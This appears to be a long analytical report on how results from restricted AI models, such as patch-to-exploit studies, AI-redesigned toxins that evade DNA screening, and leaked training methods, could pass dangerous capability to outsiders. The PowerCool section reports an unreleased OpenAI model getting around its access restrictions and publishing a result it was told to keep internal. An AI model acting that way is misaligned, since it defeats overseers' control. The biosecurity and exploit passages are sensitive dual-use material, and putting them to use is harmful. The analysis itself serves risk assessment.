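The N-day study by Xiao and colleagues tests whether a model can turn a patch into an exploit. They chose 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the code inside web pages. They gave each model the published code change and working copies of the software from before and after the fix, but no internet access. The model first had to crash the old version but not the new one, to show that it had found the right bug. Then it had to turn the crash into an exploit that could run code of the attacker's choosing.

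A similar test covered 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. This was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program. In this test, a full exploit had to give an ordinary user's account complete control of the machine.

| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws crashed, of 18 | 14 | 11 |
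| Firefox exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Windows flaws crashed, of 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Windows exploits | 8 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 was the best of the public models. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one Firefox exploit each, and the others built none. The public models came fairly close to Mythos Preview at causing crashes but were far behind at building exploits. Mythos Preview was also more reliable. When the researchers repeated the Firefox crash test 50 times per flaw, it succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

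Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

The Firefox result is worrying because Mozilla puts a fix in its public code repository before it releases the updated browser. For that first exploit, the fix was public 18 days before the release of Firefox 148, so an attacker with Mythos Preview could have had a working exploit for more than two weeks before any user could install the update. The median gap for the 18 patches was 19 days. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly minor releases.

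An attacker who relies on research outputs doesn't have Mythos Preview, so the relevant results are those of the public models, which produced two exploits from 18 Firefox patches and none from 21 Windows flaws. Xiao and colleagues ran those models with the safeguards turned off. A paying customer would therefore have to get around the safeguards to do as well, while someone with an equally capable open-weight model would face no company filters.

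Xiao and colleagues conclude that an attacker now needs only "a few thousand dollars and API access". For the Windows exploits, that was true only of people with access to Mythos Preview, who in June were Anthropic's staff and approved partners. Public models have improved since then, so the June results probably understate what an outsider can now do. Even two exploits would be enough for a serious attack if they affected software that many people were slow to update.

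The study covers only the step from patch to exploit. It doesn't establish that a restricted model found any of the flaws, and it doesn't test whether an attacker could find victims, deliver the exploit or avoid detection. The Firefox test ran the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. On the other hand, the researchers removed the maintainers' tests from the Firefox patches, and an attacker who could see those tests might find the bug more easily.

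### Attacks on flaws that Claude found

VulnCheck has tracked 442 CVE entries for flaws credited to Anthropic and lists two of them as exploited in real attacks.

The better documented case involves Ghost, a program for running websites. An Anthropic researcher using Claude found that anyone could read a Ghost site's database without logging in. According to the Anthropic ledger, he reported the flaw on 15 February 2026 and a patch was out the next day. CybelAngel's *CVE-2026-26980* reports that the security firm SentinelOne saw attacks from 27 February, eight days after the patched release. That would date the release to 19 February, three days later than the ledger does.

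A much larger wave came in May. *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* reports that XLab noticed tampered Ghost pages on 7 May and had confirmed more than 700 affected domains by 17 May. The attackers stole the key that controls a site and, as The Hacker News (2026) reports, used it to plant malicious code in the site's pages. The code was meant to trick visitors into infecting their own computers. The sites' owners had had nearly three months to update. Anthropic didn't publish its full report until 3 June, so the attackers must have worked from the patch, the public advisory or their own research.

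Ghost shows how much damage attackers can do after a good patch is released very quickly, but it probably doesn't show capability leaking from a restricted model. The ledger doesn't list the model that found the flaw, but it was most likely one already on sale, because Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, nine days after the report. There is also no evidence that the attackers used AI to build their exploit.

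The other case is a flaw in HFS, a file-sharing program. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-61500* (2026) credits Zach Hanley of the security firm Horizon3.ai, working with Claude and Anthropic Research, and gives a publication date of 13 July. Sources disagree about whether attackers have exploited the flaw. *Rejetto HFS 3.0.0*, a Pentest-Tools database entry, describes it as listed in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. As of late November, OffSeq (2026) had not found it in the catalogue or found any reports of attacks, although exploit code was available on GitHub.

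Two in 442 is a low rate, and Garrity reasonably takes it as evidence against the more alarming claims about Glasswing. The evidence is inconclusive because some attacks go unnoticed and the 442 entries are a tiny fraction of the 129,000 flaws partners say they found. But neither case shows every step from a restricted model's finding to an exploit that somebody built with an ordinary model.

### When a patch makes things worse

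Finding and fixing flaws that already exist usually makes people safer, but this depends on how quickly they update their software.

Let *p* be the chance that attackers would have found and used a flaw over some period if nobody had reported it. Let *q* be the chance that they use it once a patch has shown them where it is, and *u* the share of users who haven't updated at the time of the attack. The expected share of users exposed to an attack is *p* without the patch and *q* × *u* with it, so the patch lowers exposure when *u* is smaller than *p*/*q*. If *p* were 10% and *q* were 50%, the patch would help as long as fewer than 20% of users were still running the old version. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured *p* or *q* for flaws like these. The calculation slightly understates the benefit of patching, because defenders find it harder to notice an attack on a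 flaw they don't know about.

The risk is lowest when a company fixes software that runs only on its own servers, because it can update everything at once and attackers never see the patch. Browsers that update themselves are nearly as safe once the release is out. But while a fix is in a public repository and no update exists, *u* is 100%, and publishing the fix only adds to the danger. Mozilla's faster releases shorten that period.

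Ghost is a harder case because hundreds of sites were still vulnerable after nearly three months, and their owners might have been better off if nobody had found the flaw. But telling the maintainers was almost certainly right. The flaw let a stranger take over a site, and the model that found it was probably public, so somebody else might well have found it soon.

Net losses are most likely in devices that rarely or never get updates. Xiao and colleagues name industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected gadgets. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that could let an attacker run a convincing fake version of a bank's website. The library now has a fix, but each manufacturer still has to add it to its products and get it to customers. For a product whose maker has gone out of business, *u* may stay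 close to 100% for as long as anyone owns it.

Releasing many patches at once can also slow down people who do update. Anthropic notes that one recent Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Administrators who can't install every patch immediately have to choose which to delay, and the ratings they use may be out of date. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in the N-day study as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 13 of those 14, and a full exploit for one rated unlikely.

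Even for devices that are slow to get patches, the case for patching gets stronger as public models improve. Once attackers can find a flaw with an ordinary model, *p* rises towards *q*, and a patch helps even if few people install it. A patch that does more harm than good this year could therefore be worth having next year, provided manufacturers use the time to get it onto their devices.

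## Biological and chemical designs and laboratory methods

A method for making a dangerous virus or toxin can stay useful to attackers for decades, whereas a software flaw loses most of its value to them once people have updated. Vaccines and antidotes are the closest equivalent to a patch, but they take much longer to develop, and some agents have neither. In the patching calculation, *u*, the share of people still exposed, stays close to 100%. One biological design could therefore matter more than one bug report, and a 90-day disclosure deadline makes little sense for it.

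A biological design is much harder to use than a software exploit. An attacker can test an exploit on a laptop, but someone has to make a biological design in a laboratory before it can have any effect, and many designs turn out not to work.

The public evidence is much thinner than it is for software. It consists mainly of one sizeable randomized trial and a few demonstrations, several of which used models that were already public.

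### Toxic molecules from drug software

The best-known chemical case predates ChatGPT. Drug-discovery software proposes molecules and scores them, usually marking down any that it predicts will be toxic. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at a small drug company set their software to favor toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, it produced about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. Nobody made any of the new ones, so their toxicity is only a prediction.

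When Urbina and colleagues published an account of the experiment, they dealt with the data hazard by withholding the list of molecules. They acknowledged that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again, and they deliberately published the general idea as a warning. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper a "wake-up call" for the drug industry.

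The company had not released its software. But similar software and toxicity data were already public, and a competent computational chemist elsewhere could probably have repeated the experiment without the paper.

*A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) calls the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", since the world already has plenty of them. This is a good point about attackers who only want a weapon that works. New designs matter more when a defence depends on a list of known threats, because a new molecule won't be on the list.

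### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order rely on lists of known dangerous sequences. When a scientist orders DNA that encodes a particular protein, the company's screening software compares the order with the list. AI design tools can rewrite a protein so that its sequence is quite different but its shape, and perhaps its function, stays much the same.

In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and David Baker of the University of Washington used AI to write alternative DNA codes for a well-known toxin. The Tech (2025) reports that they sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies and that nearly all of them passed the companies' screening. When the group took a paper on this to a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute the paper.

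*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) reports that thousands of redesigned protein variants got past the screening tools. An earlier paper from the project, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, found that the tools varied and that some could not reliably catch redesigned proteins. Wittmann and colleagues held back the full results for two years while a larger team worked on a fix. The team helped build and deploy updated software, which caught many more of the variants but still missed some. The tests ran on computers, so they don't show how many of the variants would have been toxic.

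Microsoft describes this as a "cybersecurity-style response", and the comparison is fair. The screening software can be patched, even though the toxins can't, and there are few enough DNA companies that the team could work with them before publishing. Two years is still a long time compared with the 90 days that software makers usually get to fix a flaw before it is disclosed.

The team published the paper but placed its most sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation that manages access to them. Researchers who request access have to tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and experts review each request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, and successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they can use and share it. This lets specialists check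 the work, which they couldn't do with Urbina's list. It is also the closest equivalent in biology to Shevlane's structured access, although approved applicants could still leak the files they receive.

Managed access protects the details, but anyone can read the main finding in *Science*, which is that AI can disguise a protein from screening software. That finding is an idea hazard, and publishing it after the software update was much safer than publishing it before.

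The update also has limits. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) points out that someone with their own synthesis equipment can turn an AI design into a protein without any company checking the order. James Diggans, a member of the project team, sees customer checks by equipment makers as a further layer of control. A harder problem, raised by an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, is that companies screen for known proteins of concern and may have to start predicting dangerous ones that nobody has made yet.

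This project used public design tools, so nothing leaked from an unreleased model. The managed-access scheme is still a useful precedent for an AI company with a sensitive result, because the scheme doesn't depend on where the result came from.

### Virus genomes written by a model

Designing a whole genome is harder than redesigning one protein because the genes have to work together and a single mutation can ruin the genome. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) designed whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people, in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. They first posted the work in September 2025 as *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, and *Science* published it in August 2026.

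The researchers used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models trained on DNA much as chatbots are trained on text. They took a small, very well-studied phage as their guide. In Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*, senior researcher Brian Hie explains that this choice let the team see how new the model's mutations were. Of 302 candidate genomes, 16 produced working viruses, according to The Day After AI's *Stanford AI Designs 16 Functional Viruses from 302 Synthetic Genomes*.

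About 5% of the designs succeeded (16 of 302), which affects how dangerous a leaked design would be. Someone with only the 302 candidates would have to make and test them to find the 16, whereas someone with the finished results would already know which to make. As with bug reports, checking adds much of the value, for misusers as well as for everyone else.

The Day After AI also reports that Evo 2's training data left out viruses that infect humans and other animals, and that the team kept this exclusion when it trained the models further on about 14,000 related phage genomes. Unlike a chatbot's refusals and filters, this restriction affects the model's outputs. A model that has never seen such viruses should be much worse at designing them, whoever ends up with its designs. But Evo 2's weights are public, so the developers can't stop other people from training it on more data. The published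 approach may also work for other kinds of virus, and leaving data out of one model doesn't prevent that.

Because Evo 2 is public, the phage genomes designed with it gave outsiders little capability beyond what they could get from the model itself. With an unreleased genome model, outsiders would have only the published designs, and what the developer left out of the training data would matter more.

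### Anthropic's work in biology

The main 2026 cases come from Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports a test in which Mythos 5, the restricted model from June, used protein design tools without human help. It chose where on each target a drug should bind, ran the tools and fixed errors. It produced strong drug candidates for nine of 14 targets, and Anthropic says it matched or beat experienced human operators.

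These results came from a restricted model, but there's little reason to think publishing them would help someone cause harm. The candidates are meant to become medicines, and publishing them doesn't give readers the model's more worrying ability to run the design tools without an expert. A skilled person could also have used the same kinds of tools without Claude, though probably more slowly.

Mythos 5 also proposed explanations for biological findings. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred these explanations to those of earlier Opus-class models about 80% of the time. An independent study later supported one of them, about a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. This is good evidence that the explanation was right, but it also suggests that other people were close to the same answer.

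Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says that the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 are designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A published result from Mythos 5.1 could therefore contain information that Fable 5.1, the public version, would refuse to give a biologist.

The case that drew the most attention was an enzyme system. Anthropic announced it on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), as an early result from a laboratory the company had set up that spring. CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, was first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. Anthropic wanted to know whether AI could find similar oddities.

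Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, they found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and chose 20 to study more closely. One agent noticed short DNA repeats beside one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. Constantin (2026) says in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agent spotted the repeats by eye. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, and the laboratory does not handle pathogens that can infect people.

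Anthropic published a preprint, without peer review, about an enzyme system. Nobody yet knows what the system does, although the first experiments suggest it might be programmable like CRISPR. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, who finds the results interesting but says they don't demonstrate gene editing. Someone intent on misuse would gain very little from an enzyme with no known function.

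It's also doubtful that the finding was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen and whose group had studied the enzymes for four years, told CNN that his unpublished research describes "essentially the same finding". *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. The model's discovery may therefore have drawn on theirs, though Anthropic denies this. A Stanford team had also independently described a comparable but distinct system. If Mestre is right about the overlap, the finding would have become public without the model once he published.

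Hindustan Times refers to the model only as Claude, so it's unclear whether the agents ran on a model the public couldn't use. The Mythos 5 results are clearer, but that model was restricted, not unreleased. No harm has been reported from the chemical and biological work described here.

### The skill that papers leave out

People who doubt that published designs are very dangerous point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn by doing and can't easily write down. It includes recognising healthy cells by sight and noticing that a step has gone slightly wrong. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes this case in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a history of state and terrorist weapons programmes. She describes trained scientists who had written procedures and still struggled to repeat others' work, partly because they lacked experienced colleagues and good management. If well-funded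 programmes had this trouble, an outsider working only from a published document should have more.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices past this barrier. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were given a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The tasks modelled building a virus from its known genetic sequence, and used a virus not known to cause disease. Half the participants had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

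The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had designed it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

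When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These models probably gave these novices a modest benefit, and a very large one seems unlikely.

The results only partly support the tacit-knowledge argument. Almost nobody finished, even though participants were given a laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or set up equipment. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so video evidently conveys some tacit knowledge quite well.

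### Finished methods and public models

The trial tested access to models. The researchers set goals but gave participants no protocols, whether from a stronger model or any other source. Both groups could still look up published methods, so the internet group gives a rough idea of what novices can do with the existing literature. About one in fifteen people in that group completed the core tasks.

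When someone is choosing materials, a tested method from an unreleased model could help more than access to a public model. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Participants with access to the models made their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. A method that somebody had already tested would avoid those mistakes, though the reader would still need the manual skill to carry it out.

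The trial also provides little evidence about people with training, because most of its participants were undergraduates with little experience of biology. The people most likely to gain from a published result are the more skilled readers in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. Hong and colleagues note that other studies have found that AI systems speed up trained researchers. They suggest that experts ask better questions and can tell when an answer is wrong.

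A public model can explain a difficult paper, adapt general instructions to the equipment someone has, and suggest why a step failed. Safeguards should block some of this help, but they may be less effective once the dangerous part of a method is published, because many of the reader's remaining questions would be ones any biology student might ask.

Nobody appears to have measured how much a public model adds to a finished method of this kind. The closest evidence is the 1.4-fold estimate, because it compares people who had models and the published literature with people who had the literature alone. But it comes from mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case. A direct test would compare people given a finished method, a current public model, both, or neither. Researchers could run it safely with a harmless virus, as this trial did, but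 would need a considerably larger trial to get a clear answer.

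## Code and improved training methods

A better way of training AI models can't directly help someone do harm, as an exploit or a tested laboratory method can, but it could do so indirectly. Training a capable model takes a great deal of computing, and a method that reduces the amount makes every level of ability easier to reach, including levels at which a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Algorithmic efficiency refers to how much computing a given level of performance requires.

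Few criminals train large models, so an improved training method is more likely to contribute to misuse if a legitimate developer adopts it and releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Someone who wants to misuse that model then gets it somewhat sooner than they otherwise would have.

### Who gains from cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that anyone can train a better model on the same budget.

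Suppose a dangerous capability costs $10 million to reach, and a new method cuts the computing needed by a factor of 1.1, lowering the cost to about $9.1 million. Only developers with budgets between those two figures gain access to the capability, while everyone else gets a slightly better model for the same money.

The biggest spenders stay ahead as training becomes more efficient. In an illustration by Pilz, Heim and Brown with three developers of different sizes, the largest reaches "Capability X" first. The second reaches it only after efficiency has improved further, and by the time the capability has spread, the larger developers have considerably better models. This gives the leaders a chance to notice a dangerous capability and prepare for it before it becomes cheap, which helps more with software flaws than with biological weapons because a patch is much quicker to make than a vaccine.

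### The PowerCool case

In 2026, an unreleased model published a training method that it was supposed to report only inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, posted on 20 July. The model, which OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods, had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI was testing it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible.

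Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) explains the rules of the relevant track. All contestants train the same 124-million-parameter model on the same data. They can change only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters during training) and a few related settings. They try to bring the model's prediction error down to a fixed target in as few adjustments, or steps, as possible. Each entry has to beat the target by enough to rule out luck.

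The learning rate is a setting that controls the size of each training step. It usually falls near the end of training so that the model can settle, a phase called the cooldown. OpenAI's model developed PowerCool, a cooldown that follows a power-law curve. Its instructions were to post the result only to Slack, the company's internal chat. Instead, the model got around the restrictions on its outside access and posted the result to a public GitHub repository, following the contest's instructions for submitting results.

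OpenAI quickly closed the submission, number 287, but several contestants had already seen it and used the approach. The next six records, at 3,030, 2,990, 2,930, 2,925, 2,900 and 2,890 steps, all cite the submission.

Claude Opus 4.7, a public model from a rival company, set the 2,930-step record. Prime Intellect, which builds tools for automated research, ran it on the contest alongside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which used GPT-5.5. Both agents could read other people's public submissions. Opus found the submission from OpenAI's model, built on it and credited it.

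All this happened fast. Opus's submission is number 300, only 13 after the original. Prime Intellect wrote about it on 14 May, so at least three of the six records existed 67 days before OpenAI publicly said where the idea came from.

Closing the submission did not take the idea out of circulation, much as Shevlane's argument about information would predict. Closing a submission on GitHub doesn't delete it, and deletion wouldn't have removed PowerCool from the code of people who had already copied it. The idea's origin also became harder to see when Prime Intellect called the 2,990-step record the "human baseline", although that record cites the OpenAI model's work.

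The six records probably undercount the people who used the idea. The contest has a strong custom of giving credit, so copying there is unusually easy to trace, but a company that tried PowerCool in its own training would have no reason to tell anyone.

### How much PowerCool helped

OpenAI says that PowerCool led to a "significant improvement" but gives neither a figure nor the previous record. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison whose fastest entry took 3,125 steps. That may have been the previous record, but the entry is undated, and there may have been others between it and the first entry to cite PowerCool, which took 3,030 steps. If 3,125 was the previous record, the first entry to cite PowerCool used 3.0% fewer steps, and the sixth used 7.5% fewer.

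PowerCool does not account for all of that. Nilin (2026), the contestant who set the first two of these records, says in *Contra-Muon and Soft-Muon* that the 3,030-step run used a schedule that switched between two variants of the Muon optimizer. Muon evens out the strength of the different directions in which an update moves the parameters. Contra-Muon pushes the weaker directions further, while Soft-Muon holds the weakest back. Nilin explains in *Radial Brake* that the 2,990-step record added a brake on how quickly the parameters grow during training. Neither note mentions PowerCool.

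Prime Intellect's results suggest that public models were close behind anyway. In an earlier round, its two agents reached 3,037 and 3,040 steps, within ten steps of the first record to cite PowerCool. A power-law cooldown isn't among the main ingredients listed for those runs. In the next round, the agents started from newer submissions and reached 2,950 and 2,930 steps. The ingredients listed for both runs include a learning-rate power of 1.2, presumably the power-law cooldown, but the runs also use Nilin's variants and several other borrowed ideas.

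An improvement of this size also costs people little to find. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun takes "very roughly" $2,500 of human labour, so 3% would cost about $7,500. The estimate may not fit the optimizer track closely, but unless it is far too low, PowerCool does not look like something only an unreleased model could provide. Machine-learning libraries have offered similar polynomial schedules for years, so another contestant might well have tried one.

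In one round of Prime Intellect's experiment, the agents could test only ideas that passed a novelty check, and none of those ideas improved the record. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining other people's methods, but they needed new submissions from outside to keep making progress. If public models are better at using ideas than at coming up with them, a stronger unreleased model could provide the new ideas they need. PowerCool was a small idea, but more important ones could spread the same way.

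That weakness may not last. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later test of 18 models, Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps after almost nine days. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, matched Opus 4.7's 2,930. Public models thus went well past the records that PowerCool helped set, though these results don't settle whether the models could have invented PowerCool.

### From a small contest to large models

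Much of the speedrun's progress has come from reusing existing ideas. METR (2026) traced the ideas behind a 31-fold speedup between May 2024 and March 2026. Ideas imported from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6. These factors multiply, so imported and adapted ideas account for about 86% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Invented ideas have become more common since the early records.

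*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a LessWrong post, estimates that almost all of the algorithmic gains in the speedrun came from doing less computation. Such gains are more likely than chip-specific tricks to be useful to people with different hardware.

But a method that works on a small model may do much less for a large one. An earlier paper by Wen's group, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), compared newer optimizers with AdamW, the usual choice. On models with under a billion parameters, some were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, they were only 1.1 times as fast. A model of that size is about ten times as large as the speedrun model but still tiny compared with the models that worry people.

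The loss isn't always permanent. Wen and colleagues traced part of the problem to how training controls the size of the model's weights. Their fix, Hyperball, holds the size of each weight matrix constant so that training changes only its direction. With Hyperball, Muon's advantage at 1.2 billion parameters rose to 20–30%, and it grew with longer training. An idea that looks useless at scale may therefore become useful once someone publishes a fix like this.

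PowerCool hasn't had a public test of this kind. Its record runs also combined several changes that contestants had tuned together for one small model, and the best learning-rate schedule can depend on the other settings. The contest counts training steps rather than computing time, so some of the other changes may have saved steps by making each one take longer. That concern doesn't apply to PowerCool, because a learning-rate schedule doesn't slow down each step.

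A commenter on *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, another LessWrong post, compares the contest to hobbyists finding better ways to grow *E. coli*, which is unlikely to help a well-funded company. That seems right for most entries, but Muon is an important exception. According to METR, it was the only invented idea among the first 20 records. In a blog post, varunneal notes that two strong open-weight models, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, were later trained with it, so a method from a small public contest helped produce models that anyone can download. Muon would have spread the same way if an unreleased model, rather than people, had invented it.

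### How many days a method saves

If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a new method that cuts the required computing by a factor of *k* makes a capability affordable an estimated ln *k* / ln *g* years sooner than ordinary progress would.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides a reasonable value for *g*. It estimates that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. This is slightly under 3x a year, with a range of about 1.8x to 5.3x. A rate of 6x is above this range but might suit a period in which AI speeds up AI research.

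| Cut in computing | Days saved at 3x a year | Days saved at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03x | 10 | 6 |
| 1.1x | 32 | 19 |
| 1.3x | 87 | 53 |
| 2x | 230 | 141 |

If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a method that cuts it by a factor of 1.1 brings that capability forward by about a month. The gain is smaller when progress is faster, because the rest of the field catches up sooner. If PowerCool caused the whole drop from 3,125 steps to 3,030 and worked equally well on the largest models, it would have brought capabilities forward by about ten days at the 3x rate.

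These numbers assume that the method works fully at scale, that developers adopt it immediately, and that nobody else would have found it. The first assumption matters a lot. The optimizers that Wen's group tested lost most of their advantage between small models and models with 1.2 billion parameters, and a drop in advantage from 1.3x to 1.1x reduces the saving from 87 days to 32.

Dropping the third assumption can eliminate the saving. Suppose an open-weight developer would reach a dangerous capability in a year without the method, or 32 days earlier with it. If someone else would have published the same method within six months, the developer would have had it in time anyway, so the unreleased model's publication would not change the date. The full 32 days apply only if nobody else would have found the method for about 11 months. That seems unlikely for a learning-rate schedule in a busy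 public contest, but quite possible for an idea that a company's best internal model found after months of work.

A stream of improved methods would matter more than any single one. Ten improvements of 1.1x each would cut computing by a factor of about 2.6 if they multiplied perfectly, equal to roughly ten months of progress at 3x a year. They rarely do. When Prime Intellect had its agents remove components from their best run, the record improved by about 20 steps because some of the components had been making it worse.

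### Improvements that stay with the company

Some of the best-known training improvements found by AI have been of little use to outsiders. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models write and revise programs while an automatic test scores each version. One program it found helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and Google said this recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. Another sped up a key calculation in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

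These savings are valuable to a company of Google's size. But by the formula, a 1% cut in training compute is worth about three days at 3x a year. Another developer might gain less, because the programs were fitted to Google's own hardware and workloads.

Google also published mathematical results from AlphaEvolve, including a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known before. Anyone can use that result, but it does little to make training cheaper in practice. AlphaEvolve is only a partial example of an unreleased model's output, because the system was internal at first but customers could already use versions of the Gemini models behind it.

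A company has a commercial reason to keep its best training methods secret, because publishing them helps competitors. Companies therefore probably publish major efficiency gains deliberately less often than they publish proofs or bug reports. But accidents like PowerCool can happen even when a company wants to keep a method secret.

### AI-written code in products

Companies also ship code that their internal models have written, either inside products or as open-source software. Code passes on a model's capability when it does something the recipient couldn't otherwise do. An efficient training program is one example, and the HAWK attack code that Anthropic published would be another if anyone relied on HAWK. Most code in ordinary products, such as a settings menu, gives misusers nothing dangerous, however capable the model that wrote it.

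How easily others can reuse code also depends on how it is released. Code that runs only on a company's servers stays there, although users can see what it does. A downloaded app contains the finished program, which a specialist can reverse-engineer with some effort. Open-source code is the easiest to reuse because anyone can read it, and its comments and revision history may show why it works.

Records of the work, such as the reasoning record that Anthropic published with its AES attack, can also be useful. Prime Intellect released its agents' notes, scripts and logs from about 10,000 training runs, which used around 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. The agents used public models, so outsiders with enough computing power could have produced most of this material themselves. Similar records from an unreleased model could help a competing developer more.

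Flaws in AI-written code are a separate problem. If an internal model leaves a security hole in a popular program, an attacker can exploit the mistake but doesn't gain any of the model's abilities. The hole could be as harmful as one left by a human programmer. The right comparison is with the number of holes that human programmers would have left in the same program. A more capable model might leave fewer holes per line but still add to the total by writing much more code.

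## Models trained on the unreleased model's outputs

A developer can also use an unreleased model to help train another model. A trained model is the only kind of research output that people can query with their own questions.

Training on an unreleased model's outputs could pass its abilities to outsiders in two ways. The developer might use the model to train a successor (a later model built with an earlier one's data, code, grading or weights) and then release the successor. Or outsiders might train their own models on outputs the developer has published. Successors probably inherit much more of the model's abilities, because the developer can generate as much training data as it likes, while outsiders have only what it chose to publish.

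### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher's choices. In the simplest version:

1. The developer collects a large set of prompts.
2. The teacher answers them.
3. The developer removes answers that are wrong, unsafe or badly formatted.
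4. The student trains on the rest, which adjusts its parameters so that it becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) calls this hard-label distillation, because the student sees only the tokens that the teacher picked. In soft-label distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens. If a sentence begins "The capital of Australia is", a hard label gives the student only "Canberra". A soft label might give 95% for "Canberra" and 3% for "Sydney", which is more information from the same sentence. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position.

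The teacher can also grade the student's answers, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude this way.

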